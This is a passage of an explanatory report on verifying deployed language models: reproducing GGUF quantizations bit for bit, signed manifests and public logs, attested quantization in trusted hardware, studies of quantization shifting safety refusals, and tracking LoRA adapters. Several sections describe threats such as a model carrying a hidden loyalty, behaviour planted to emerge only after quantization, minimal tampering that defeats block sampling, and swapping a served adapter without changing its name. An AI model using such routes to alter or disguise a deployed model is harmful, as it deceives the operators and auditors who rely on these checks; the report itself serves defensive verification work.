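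The same W, θ, C and M may produce different files in different environments, even without tampering. If only one file is possible, the agency can compare hashes and get a clear answer. Otherwise, a mismatch might result from tampering or just from using a different computer.

### A census of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to find out how many widely used models an outsider could rebuild from published information. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, the Q4_K_M version where possible, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 megabytes. This is the header, where GGUF stores its settings.

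They then checked whether an outsider could get the full-precision weights, the calibration file, the quantizer version and a description of the environment. None of the 198 repositories passed.

GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's version or the environment, so no publisher could have passed based on the header alone. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards, the descriptions publishers write for each model. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, and 18 of those came from two publishers' templates. None gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter most. Sixty cards mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only to describe where the model would run.

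The weights and calibration files are easier to find. An outsider could get both for 148 of the 198 repositories, or about 75%. That is probably an overestimate, because it counts a fine-tuned model whenever its declared base model is public, even though rebuilding from the base model would give the wrong file. If the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF, the number drops to 111, or 56%. The census also treated files with no record of calibration as uncalibrated, although llama.cpp lets a publisher hide that record.

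So the zero shows that publishers disclose too little, but it doesn't rule out rebuilding their files. An outsider can guess the missing details and retry until the SHA-256 hashes match, which doesn't happen by chance. Liu and Tsai found at least three files in their sample that could be rebuilt this way, and didn't measure the rate for the rest.

Guessing also worked in *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), which used the developers' original weights to rebuild five faulty files from the official Ollama library. The files' metadata had no calibration entries, so Patodiya assumed the publisher had not used calibration. Four files of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, matched the rebuilds in all 434 tensors, even though Patodiya probably used a newer llama.cpp than the library did. The fifth, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, matched in all 197 tensors after Patodiya changed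 the format of 32 tensors in the rebuild to follow the published file.

### How a compiler changes the weights

Liu and Tsai next tested whether the environment matters. They quantized one 16-bit file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the same release of llama.cpp on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. They used four formats and no calibration file.

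Ten runs on the same machine always gave the same file. Between the two machines, the files differed for three of the four formats and matched only for Q8_0, an 8-bit format that doesn't search for scales.

The developer of a tool called ggufpacker had already traced the difference to a compiler setting. Many processors can compute a × b + c in one step, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and rounds correctly. When it computes 1.25 × 1.25 − 1.56, it gets 0 if it multiplies first, because 1.5625 rounds to 1.56, and 0.0025 if it does everything in one step.

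When two candidate scales for a block are almost equally good, these small differences can decide which one the search picks, and a different scale can change the codes of the weights in that block. In the 4-bit file, the Arm build and a build without fused operations gave different values for about 0.22% of the weights. The metadata was identical, so removing a field such as a timestamp would not have made the files match. The share of differing bytes grew with model size in tests at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights.

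Compilers set their own defaults for fused operations. Intel's compiler allows them by default, even across separate statements in the code (Intel, 2026). The compiler on the Apple machine also uses them. Recent x86 builds of llama.cpp don't, because they target basic processors that lack the instruction.

The compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` fixes this by forbidding fused operations. With it, all four formats came out identical on both machines. Liu and Tsai measured its effect on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The 4-bit file scored 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it. This 0.06% difference was about the size of its standard error, so the option may not affect quality at all. They tested quality on only one model and one format, but the ggufpacker developer also reported practically no change.

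### The trial on eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files that people download. They chose four repositories by the publisher bartowski, who includes the full-precision GGUF and the calibration file and names the llama.cpp release used. They took a Q4_K_M file and a Q8_0 file from each, for eight in total.

One of the eight matched with only the information on the model cards. For the others, Liu and Tsai had to supply one or two details that the cards leave out. The first was the recipe, because bartowski had kept the Qwen3.5 models' unusual tensors at 32 bits and given others more bits than the preset does, so 75 to 100 tensors had a different format from the preset's. The agency could copy the recipe from the file's header, which lists every tensor's format because llama.cpp needs it to read the file. The second was the setting for fused operations, which matters on Arm processors.

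The table gives the number of tensors that matched exactly. The Arm results are from builds with fused operations off.

| File | Tensors | x86, model card only | x86, details supplied | Arm, details supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
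| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

Seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, and five on Arm. Two of the files that didn't match on Arm each differed in only one tensor, which contained blocks of zeros. x86 and Arm processors write different codes for such a block, though every code stands for zero.

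The one failure on x86, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B, is more serious. bartowski made it with an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its quantization code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. They never found the environment bartowski used. Four honest rebuilds of a smaller model from the same release produced three different files, and none matched the published one.

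Other tests suggest that the recipe problem is common and easy to fix. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model on x86. All 23 matched when they used the recipe, but none matched from the label alone. For a Granite model that IBM trained and bartowski quantized, the number of matching tensors rose from 263 to all 363.

Liu and Tsai also tested the step before quantization, which produces a 16-bit file. For one model, they converted the developer's original files with the converter that bartowski had named and got exactly the published 16-bit file. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata. If the conversion could also be reproduced for Heron, the agency could start with the files that Northlake signed instead of the unsigned 16-bit file.

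These cases are favourable because bartowski discloses more than most publishers and the largest model in the trial had 7 billion weights, a tenth of Heron's 70 billion. The method doesn't obviously depend on size, but a model as large as Heron will have more blocks where two scales fit almost equally well, so Millbrook would need to use the right compiler setting.

### The calibration file has to come from the publisher

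In the trial, Liu and Tsai used bartowski's own calibration files. They also tried to make one themselves for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, using the sample text linked in the model card and the same release of llama.cpp.

All 186 entries were there, with the correct token counts, but none of the importance values was identical to bartowski's. They typically differed by about 0.0055%, and the values from the Arm and x86 computers also differed from each other. Turning off fused operations didn't help. Liu and Tsai suspect that bartowski added up the values with a method they hadn't tested.

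Quantizing with the new calibration file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, even though the difference seems small. A publisher therefore has to release the exact calibration file, not just name the text, and include its hash in the signed record. If Millbrook has deleted its calibration file, the agency will probably never be able to rebuild the model exactly, even with every other detail.

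### A manifest, independent rebuilders and a public log

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs. Millbrook's would contain:

- the hash of the 16-bit weights it quantized
- the recipe, with the format of every tensor
- the hash of the calibration file, which it would also publish
- the release of llama.cpp, the compiler, the processor type and the setting for fused operations
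- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantization and publish a signed match or mismatch in a public log. The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove a mismatch. The agency would hash its own copy of Millbrook's file, look up that hash and read the results, without downloading Heron's 140 gigabytes.

If an honest build can produce only one file, a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false one. A rebuilder might report a mismatch by mistake or lie about one, but others can check by running the same manifest. A false report of a match is more dangerous, because a rebuilder that colludes with Millbrook could vouch for a bad file. The agency would want matches from several organisations with no ties to Millbrook, or it could rebuild the file itself.

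The rebuilders also have to do the conversion themselves. Patodiya found that the Phi-3.5-mini file in the Ollama library was identical to two files with unrelated names on Hugging Face, and had the same tensors as a third. Someone who only compared these files might have taken them for separate conversions that agreed.

All the parts already exist. Sigstore runs a public log of signatures, and in-toto statements can hold the manifest. SLSA provenance has general fields that could list the calibration file as a dependency and the compiler setting as a build parameter, but it doesn't require either. Someone with a different type of computer can't work out how to build an equivalent program from the tool hash in Sharif's draft. Liu and Tsai recommend that the draft and the CycloneDX format require both the calibration file and the environment.

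A developer can also quantize its own model, which removes the outside company from the chain. IBM makes GGUF versions of its Granite models using build scripts on GitHub and names the release of llama.cpp it used, b9850 for Granite 4.2. If Northlake did the same for Heron, the agency could deal with one signer. A rebuild would still be useful for catching tampering with the file inside Northlake after the training team had signed the weights.

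If the agency did its own rebuild of Millbrook's file, it would proceed like this:

1. Download Heron and check it against Northlake's signed manifest.
2. Convert it to a 16-bit GGUF with the converter that Millbrook names, and compare the hash with the one in Millbrook's manifest.
3. Download Millbrook's calibration file and check its hash.
4. Compile the named release of llama.cpp with the same setting for fused operations.
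5. Quantize the 16-bit file with Millbrook's recipe.
6. Hash each tensor and compare it with the same tensor in Millbrook's file.
7. Compare the metadata, including the tokenizer and chat template.

The agency can't compare hashes of the two whole files, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the user's computer into the header. Comparing only the tensors would avoid that problem but miss an altered chat template, so the last step is separate. Keeping Heron, the 16-bit version and both quantized files takes about 370 gigabytes. A government agency can easily store that much, and it has to do this only once for each release.

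### Checking only a sample of the blocks

The agency could save work by rebuilding only some of the blocks. Millbrook could put all the blocks into a Merkle tree, and the agency would choose some at random, rebuild them and compare them with Millbrook's.

Let N be the number of blocks, m the number that someone has altered and k the number that the agency checks. The probability of finding at least one altered block is

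P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses every altered block.

If 10 of 1,000,000 blocks are altered and the agency checks 100,000, each altered block has a 90% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all 10 are outside it is about 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. The agency would therefore find an alteration about 65% of the time by checking a tenth of the blocks.

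The method is good at catching widespread changes and poor at catching rare ones. For the same million blocks, the agency would need the following samples to have a 95% chance of finding an alteration:

| Altered blocks | Blocks to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The required sample grows roughly in proportion to N/m. A careful saboteur would change as little as possible, so sampling is weakest against the attacker the agency has most reason to fear. Sampling also saves less than it seems to, because to rebuild even one block, the agency needs the matching piece of the parent and proof that it is genuine. Northlake's manifest has one hash for each large file, and the agency can check that hash only if it has the whole file. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild wherever one is possible. Statistically comparing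 a file with an approximate rebuild can't replace an exact match, because it can miss a deliberate change.

### Is the software ready?

Pull request 25353 would make llama.cpp's quantization reproducible by default by compiling the quantization code with fused operations off. The ggufpacker developer opened it in July 2026, and it was still open in September. Bevenius (2026) announced the project's version 1.0.0 milestone on 13 November in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*. Millbrook can set the option itself when it compiles the program, so the agency should ask which setting Millbrook used, whatever the version number.

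ggufpacker packages the inputs to a set of quantized files as recipes, then uses public build machines to check that different computers derive the same bytes. According to Liu and Tsai, it already publishes signed statements of exact matches for files made with the compiler fix. For files from before the fix, it can rebuild Q8_0 versions exactly, but most k-quants need a correction on top of the rebuild, and ggufpacker can't attest those. A correction could contain a deliberate change as easily as a rounding difference.

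A supplier can now use free tools to make a quantized file that others can check. Most files already on public hubs will be harder to check, and the only full solution for them may be to quantize the models again and record everything this time.

### What an exact match doesn't show

A file that matches its rebuild may still be useless. Patodiya ran 305 files from the official Ollama library on programming tasks and found seven that solved at most 6 of 164. Five of the seven matched their rebuilds exactly, so they had not been corrupted. The publisher had quantized small models to 2 or 3 bits per weight without a calibration file. A calibrated 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 106 to 113 of the tasks, while the published version solved none.

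The first version of that study wrongly reported that the faulty files were defective conversions, after Patodiya compared them with calibrated files from another publisher. Only rebuilding them with the same recipe showed that the recipe was the problem. An agency that finds a mismatch should likewise check that it used the right recipe before it accuses anyone.

Patodiya's results also show how much the calibration file affects a quantized model. The manifest would show which file Millbrook used, and the rebuild would confirm it, but neither would show that Millbrook chose it in good faith. The agency could reduce the risk of a bad-faith choice by requiring a calibration file from Northlake or by making its own and asking Millbrook to use it.

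Re-derivation also can't reveal a secret loyalty that Heron already had when Northlake signed it, because an honest quantization could preserve the loyalty and every tensor would match. It can't reveal behaviour that an attacker builds into the full-precision weights to appear only after quantization, either. The agency would have to examine the model itself to find such problems.

Finally, Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's own quantization, which runs on the CPU, with models of up to 14 billion weights. Other popular methods, such as GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, often run on GPUs. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, so there may be no single correct file to compare with. Liu and Tsai suggest that these methods may need attestation by trusted hardware instead of a rebuild.

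## Quantizing a model inside attested hardware

To rebuild Millbrook's file, an outsider needs Heron's full-precision weights and a quantizer that produces the same bytes every time. But Northlake might keep the weights secret, and GPU methods such as AWQ and GPTQ may give slightly different results on each run. The alternative is to quantize the model once inside a trusted execution environment, whose hardware signs a statement of which program ran and what it reported.

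*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the University of Cambridge. The system is meant to let a company that won't share its weights and an auditor who won't share the test questions produce a score that both trust. It uses quantization because its hardware has too little memory for large models at full precision.

### Linking two hashes in an enclave

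The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. An enclave is a small virtual machine with no permanent storage. Suppose Northlake sells the agency only a 4-bit Heron and keeps the full-precision weights to itself. The preparation step would go like this:

1. The server starts an enclave from a published image, which contains all the software the enclave will run. The hardware measures the image.
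2. The enclave generates a pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and the measurement.
3. Northlake checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the image it expects. It now knows that the matching private key exists only inside that program.
4. Northlake encrypts Heron with a fresh secret key, encrypts the secret key with the enclave's public key, and sends both.
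5. The enclave recovers the secret key, decrypts Heron and quantizes it.
6. The enclave hashes both versions, and the hardware signs a second statement containing the two hashes and the measurement.
7. The enclave returns the quantized file to Northlake in encrypted form, publishes the second statement in a public log, and shuts down.

The agency hashes the file it bought, finds the statement with that hash, and checks Amazon's signature and the measurement. It then compares the parent's hash with the one Northlake signed after training. This comparison works only if the enclave hashes Heron the same way Northlake did for its manifest. The agency does not need a copy of the full Heron.

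The statement contains less than the manifest that Liu and Tsai propose. In the published pseudocode, the quantizer takes only the model as input, so the recipe and any calibration file have to be part of the image, where the measurement covers them. Step 7 of the pseudocode also has an error that implementers should correct. It encrypts the finished model with a value that was already sent over the network, where an eavesdropper could have copied it. The paper's text specifies the correct key.

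### From the audit to a user's answer

The audit uses the same key exchange. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. Northlake sends the encrypted quantized model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the program. The enclave then publishes the score with a hardware-signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.

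The pseudocode also differs from this description. The signed data contains only the hashes, and the enclave publishes the score next to them. A system built that way would let someone pair a genuine statement with a false score, so the score has to go inside the signed data.

To answer a user's question, an enclave first downloads the statements from the quantization and the audit and includes them in its own opening statement. Northlake loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. The user then sends the question encrypted. The reply comes with a new statement covering the model's hash, the question, the reply and the audit score. The user could later show this statement to a regulator. The signed answers in Sharif's draft don't by themselves show which model ran.

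If the server runs the quantized Heron, which is the version the auditor tested, the audit applies directly, and the link between the two hashes traces the model back to Northlake's signed checkpoint. If the server runs the full Heron, that link is its only connection to the audited version.

### What the prototype cost and scored

Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, in the enclave. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (which measures toxic replies). They compared the enclave with ordinary servers running the same 4-bit model and with a GPU running the 16-bit original.

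| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores, 4-bit | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores, 4-bit | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about twice as much as an ordinary server, mainly because it needs a larger machine for the same number of working cores. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for the ordinary four-core server, while the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. An audit that generated 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

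The accuracy gap is smaller than it looks. Three runs of the same 4-bit model differed by 4 points, and excluding replies the grading program couldn't read raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. The GPU run also used a different context size, so quantization may not explain all of the remaining gap.

The toxicity figures are too coarse to show a difference. The model gave 12 toxic replies in the enclave and 13 on the GPU. With 500 prompts, a measured rate of 2.4% is compatible with a true rate of about 1.4% to 4.1%. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts, or about nine in a sample of 500, are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

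### Can an audit of the quantized model stand for the original?

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could deploy the full model and use the link to convince others that the audit of the quantized version is a valid approximation. But the link shows only that one file came from the other, not that the two behave alike, and later experiments suggest that they often don't.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit versions. Of 400 prompts designed to get around its safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. An auditor who tested only the 4-bit version would have judged the original safer than it was. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content more often at 4 bits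 (24.2%) than at 16 bits (18.0%).

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size. These moved the models in both directions, with an average effect close to zero, so the original shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. This weakens the case for limiting the size of the error, as Sharif's draft does, because errors of equal size can affect behaviour differently. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format shifted neither Llama-3.2-3B nor Qwen2.5-3B.

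A good score on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a quantized model is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the model refused far fewer harmful requests. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ versions. Q4_K_M never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, although one of the six Q4_K_M versions still failed Kadadekar's overall safety screen. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same mismatch in medicine, where the model that best kept its accuracy at 4 bits was not the most robust on safety.

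Schnabl and colleagues used Q4_K_M when they compared levels of quantization, so their approximation may have been fairly good. It can't be good in general, because small changes to Heron can disappear in rounding. The 4-bit file and its audit score would then stay the same, and the audit wouldn't test how those changes affected the full model.

Auditors should therefore test the version that users will get. If the agency runs the 4-bit Heron, it needs an audit of that version.

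### Attestation compared with a rebuild

Attestation has practical advantages over a rebuild. The quantization runs only once, so it doesn't matter whether a second run would give the same bytes. The parent's weights stay secret, and checking a signature and a few hashes is far less work than rebuilding 43 gigabytes. But a rebuild doesn't require the agency to trust anyone, including the hardware maker. With Nitro Enclaves, the agency has to trust Amazon, which also owns the server.

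The agency also has to trust the program in the enclave. If Millbrook wrote an image that fine-tuned Heron to favour a foreign supplier before quantizing it, the hardware would still sign a genuine statement linking Heron's hash to the altered file. The only warning would be a measurement that the agency didn't recognise. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the image and its build scripts so that anyone can inspect the code, rebuild the image and compute the expected measurement, but somebody competent still has to read the code.

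To reduce the dependence on one vendor, they suggest running every step on several kinds of TEE, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. This makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the TEEs would expose the weights. If two kinds of hardware produce slightly different quantized files, each signature covers a different file and neither supports the other. Two vendors can vouch for the same file only if the quantization is repeatable, and attestation was meant to remove that requirement.

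For a model with public weights, the two methods combine well. The prototype runs llama.cpp on a CPU, the same software Liu and Tsai used to rebuild files. If the image fixed the compiler setting that makes the output repeatable, anyone who doubted the hardware could also rebuild the file.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around TEEs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for servers, lists attacks published in each year from 2024 to 2026. Some interfere with the server's memory, for example by placing a device between the memory and the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. Someone with that secret could sign a statement about a program that never ran.

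Physical attacks matter most when whoever makes the claim owns the machine. If Millbrook quantized Heron on a server in its own office, it would have the physical access such an attack requires. The agency would do better to insist that Millbrook use a data centre run by a company with no stake in the result.

A signed quantization also has to remain credible for as long as the agency uses the file. If researchers break the security of that type of hardware two years later, the agency can't tell whether somebody had already exploited the flaw. Northlake could repeat the quantization on newer hardware, but unless the result was identical, the agency would have to replace its file.

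### Atlas and attested work on GPUs

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel Labs, applies the idea to a model's whole lifecycle. Every step that changes a model runs in a TEE and produces a signed record. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a buyer can trace a model back through fine-tuning to the original training. The records use C2PA's format and go into an extended version of Sigstore's public log. In preliminary tests of fine-tuning small language models, the system added less than 8% to the training time.

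Atlas protects the work done on the CPU but not on the GPU, where most of the computation happens. A follow-up later that year, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), moved the hashing onto the GPU. The paper listed hardware attestation as a future feature that depended on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for connecting a protected virtual machine to a GPU.

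In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) showed that existing hardware could already do much of this. They ran their system on an Intel server with TDX (Intel's TEE) and an Nvidia H100 GPU that produces its own signed evidence. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ took 813 seconds, against 774 seconds in the same protected machine without the measurements, an overhead of about 5%. Most of the extra time was spent hashing the models, and producing the signed evidence took less than a second.

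Their record also covers more than the Cambridge one. Besides the hashes of both models, it includes the tokenizer, the settings, the type of change and the GPU's evidence, with an optional entry for a dataset. But they treated this quantization as having no dataset, even though AWQ uses sample text to decide which weights matter. A record for Heron should include the hash of the sample text, for the same reason that a GGUF publisher should release its calibration file.

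Signing answers one at a time is relatively slow, because the system hashes the whole model each time. One question to Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, while a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227.

Neither Atlas nor the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues is designed to withstand physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing.

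### The price of confidential GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version of their system might reduce the overhead to about five times. Measurements from 2026 are much lower, though they vary with the chip and software settings.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that an unprotected H100 server produced 18% to 21% more text per second than a protected one at a fixed rate of requests. Users of the protected server waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word.

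*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with well-chosen settings, and 30% to 40% with standard software as shipped. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found losses of 13% to 27% on a different Blackwell chip and traced them to the encrypted connection between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU itself computed at almost exactly its normal speed. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss in one test. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure.

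This overhead matters little for a quantization that happens once per release. The newer chips also remove the reason to audit a quantized stand-in. The Blackwell chip that Asad and Grunseid tested has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold the full 140-gigabyte Heron, so an auditor could test it directly. A larger model would need several GPUs. Yin and Wang got confidential virtual machines with two connected GPUs to work, but the software that controls the connections runs on the host, and the customer gets no signed evidence of what that software is.

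## Adapters added to a signed base model

Even if the agency has tied its quantized file to Heron, it may be running more than that file. Suppose it wants answers in its house style, and Millbrook trains a LoRA adapter on 5,000 of the agency's past reports. Heron's files still match Northlake's manifest, but the agency's staff are now using a model that Northlake has never seen.

### What the adapter adds to each layer

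A layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W. In LoRA, the training software freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The layer then computes

Wx + BAx

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. In a rank-16 adapter, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. At that ratio, an adapter for all of Heron would take about 550 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the base.

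Let W be the 2×2 matrix of the four Heron weights from the rounding example, with 0.31 and −0.12 in the top row and 0.07 and 0.48 in the bottom row. Let A be the row (0.5, −0.2) and B the column (0.1, 0.2). Their product BA has 0.05 and −0.02 in the top row and 0.10 and −0.04 in the bottom row. For the input x = (1, 2), the base gives Wx = (0.07, 1.03), the adapter gives BAx = (0.01, 0.02), and the layer's output is their sum, (0.08, 1.05).

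The server can do this without changing W. An engineer can also merge the adapter into the base model by adding BA to W and saving the result. The saved matrix here has 0.36 and −0.14 in the top row and 0.17 and 0.44 in the bottom row. It also gives (0.08, 1.05), but all four weights differ from those in W, so the hash does too.

The agency can check a folded model from Millbrook in much the same way as a quantized one. If it has Heron and the adapter, it can repeat the addition and compare the files. This is simpler than repeating a quantization because the software doesn't search for scales, though the number format still affects the last digits. If it doesn't have the adapter, it can subtract Heron's weights from the folded ones. If Millbrook did only what it claims, each difference is a matrix of rank 16 or less, plus rounding noise. Finding this would show that the change has the form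 of a small adapter, but not what the adapter does.

### Quantizing before or after the addition

The agency runs a 4-bit Heron, so someone has to decide whether to round the weights before or after adding the change. The table uses the four weights above and the same scale of 0.1.

| Heron's weight | Change from the adapter | Exact sum | Quantize Heron, then add | Add, then quantize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
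| 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.1 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.4 |

For the weight 0.31, quantizing first gives the code 3, or 0.3, and the server then adds the adapter's 0.05 to get 0.35. Merging the adapter first gives 0.36, which rounds to the code 4, or 0.4. Both results come from the same base and adapter. In the second row, merging first erases the adapter's change, because −0.12 and −0.14 both round to −0.1.

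If Millbrook no longer has the 16-bit Heron, it could add the changes to the 4-bit weights and round again. The fourth weight would then go from 0.5 to 0.46 and back to 0.5, whereas adding the changes to the 16-bit weights and rounding once gives 0.4.

Companies put adapters on heavily quantized models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), for example, describes an on-device model with about 3 billion weights that Apple trained to work at 2 bits per weight. Each weight has only four possible codes, so merging in a small change and rounding again would leave most codes unchanged. It therefore makes sense to keep adapters separate on such a model.

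Kaya found that the pattern of rounding errors can shift a model's safety behaviour, so the agency should test the adapter by applying it in the same order as its server does.

### An identity for the whole combination

The deployed configuration is the exact combination of weights, precision, adapters, template and software that serves users. The agency can decide what the record of this configuration must contain by asking what someone could change while every hash recorded so far still matched.

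- **Base hash.** This is the root hash from Northlake's manifest, or the hash of the quantized file if the server uses one.
- **Adapter hashes.** Each has to cover the adapter's weights and its configuration file.
- **Scaling factors.** Software normally multiplies BA by a factor before adding it. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.31 would become 0.41 instead of 0.36.
- **Order.** The record has to show whether someone quantized Heron before or after adding the change.
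- **Precision.** This includes the number format of the base, of the adapter and of the calculation itself.
- **Chat template.** A fine-tuned model may need its own template, and a different template gives the model different input for the same conversation.
- **Target layers.** A server may apply an adapter to only some of the layers it was trained for.
- **Software.** The release and its settings determine how the server reads and combines everything else.

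The agency can write these entries in a fixed format and hash them to get one identifier. For example, changing the factor from 1 to 2 would change the identifier even though the weight files stayed the same. Northlake would still sign the base and Millbrook the adapter, but whoever runs the server has to sign the combination. Test results should refer to this identifier, because a test of Heron alone doesn't cover Heron with the adapter.

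Apple's adapters had a simple version of one of these links. In August 2025, a developer explained on the Apple Developer Forums that Apple's training toolkit writes a signature for the base model into each adapter, and the device compares it with its own model before loading the adapter. The developer's adapter trained on a test version of macOS but then failed this comparison. The toolkit copied the signature from a fixed line in its code, so it identified the base model the toolkit was written for rather than the weights the developer had used. The check could prevent accidental mismatches, but anyone able to edit the adapter file could insert the expected signature.

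The comparison also made adapters hard to maintain. A developer noted in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, another thread on Apple's forums, that each adapter works with one version of the system model and needs retraining when the model changes. Apple has since dropped the feature. According to its *Foundation Models adapter training*, version 26.0.0 is the toolkit's last release and doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems.

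### Swapping adapters per request in vLLM

vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, can use a different adapter for each request. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the operator starts the server with a base model and a list of adapters, each with a name and a path. A user selects an adapter by entering its name in the request's "model" field, where the name of the base model would otherwise go. The server handles requests for the base and for various adapters side by side. Two people at the agency could therefore get answers from two different models while the hash of the base weights stayed the same.

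The server can also choose an adapter itself. Some speech models, such as IBM's Granite Speech, have an adapter that the server should apply whenever a request contains audio, and the operator can make this automatic. But vLLM allows only one adapter per request, so if a request contains two kinds of media with separate adapters, it applies neither. A record that only lists the adapters on the server wouldn't show which one, if any, the server used for a given answer.

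An operator can also allow the server to load adapters while it is running. vLLM's developers advise against this in production unless the system is isolated and fully trusted. With the option on, a program can add an adapter by sending the server a name and a path. When a request contains a name that the server doesn't recognise, an extension can look for an adapter with that name in a local folder, or in Hugging Face repositories that the operator has listed, and load it. The adapter then stays available to other users.

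The most important setting here replaces an adapter's weights without changing its name. It is useful in reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions of an adapter while the server answers requests. Someone with access to the loading interface could use it to swap the agency's "house-style" adapter for an altered copy. Staff would keep requesting "house-style", and a new check of Heron's files would still pass.

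The server's own records would be of limited help. The list of available models it publishes has three relevant fields for each adapter: the adapter's name, where its files came from, and its parent. The parent is the name that the operator entered for the base model, and it is blank if the operator used the older way of listing adapters. None of these fields is a hash of the weights, so all three would stay the same if someone overwrote the adapter's files and reloaded them from the same path.

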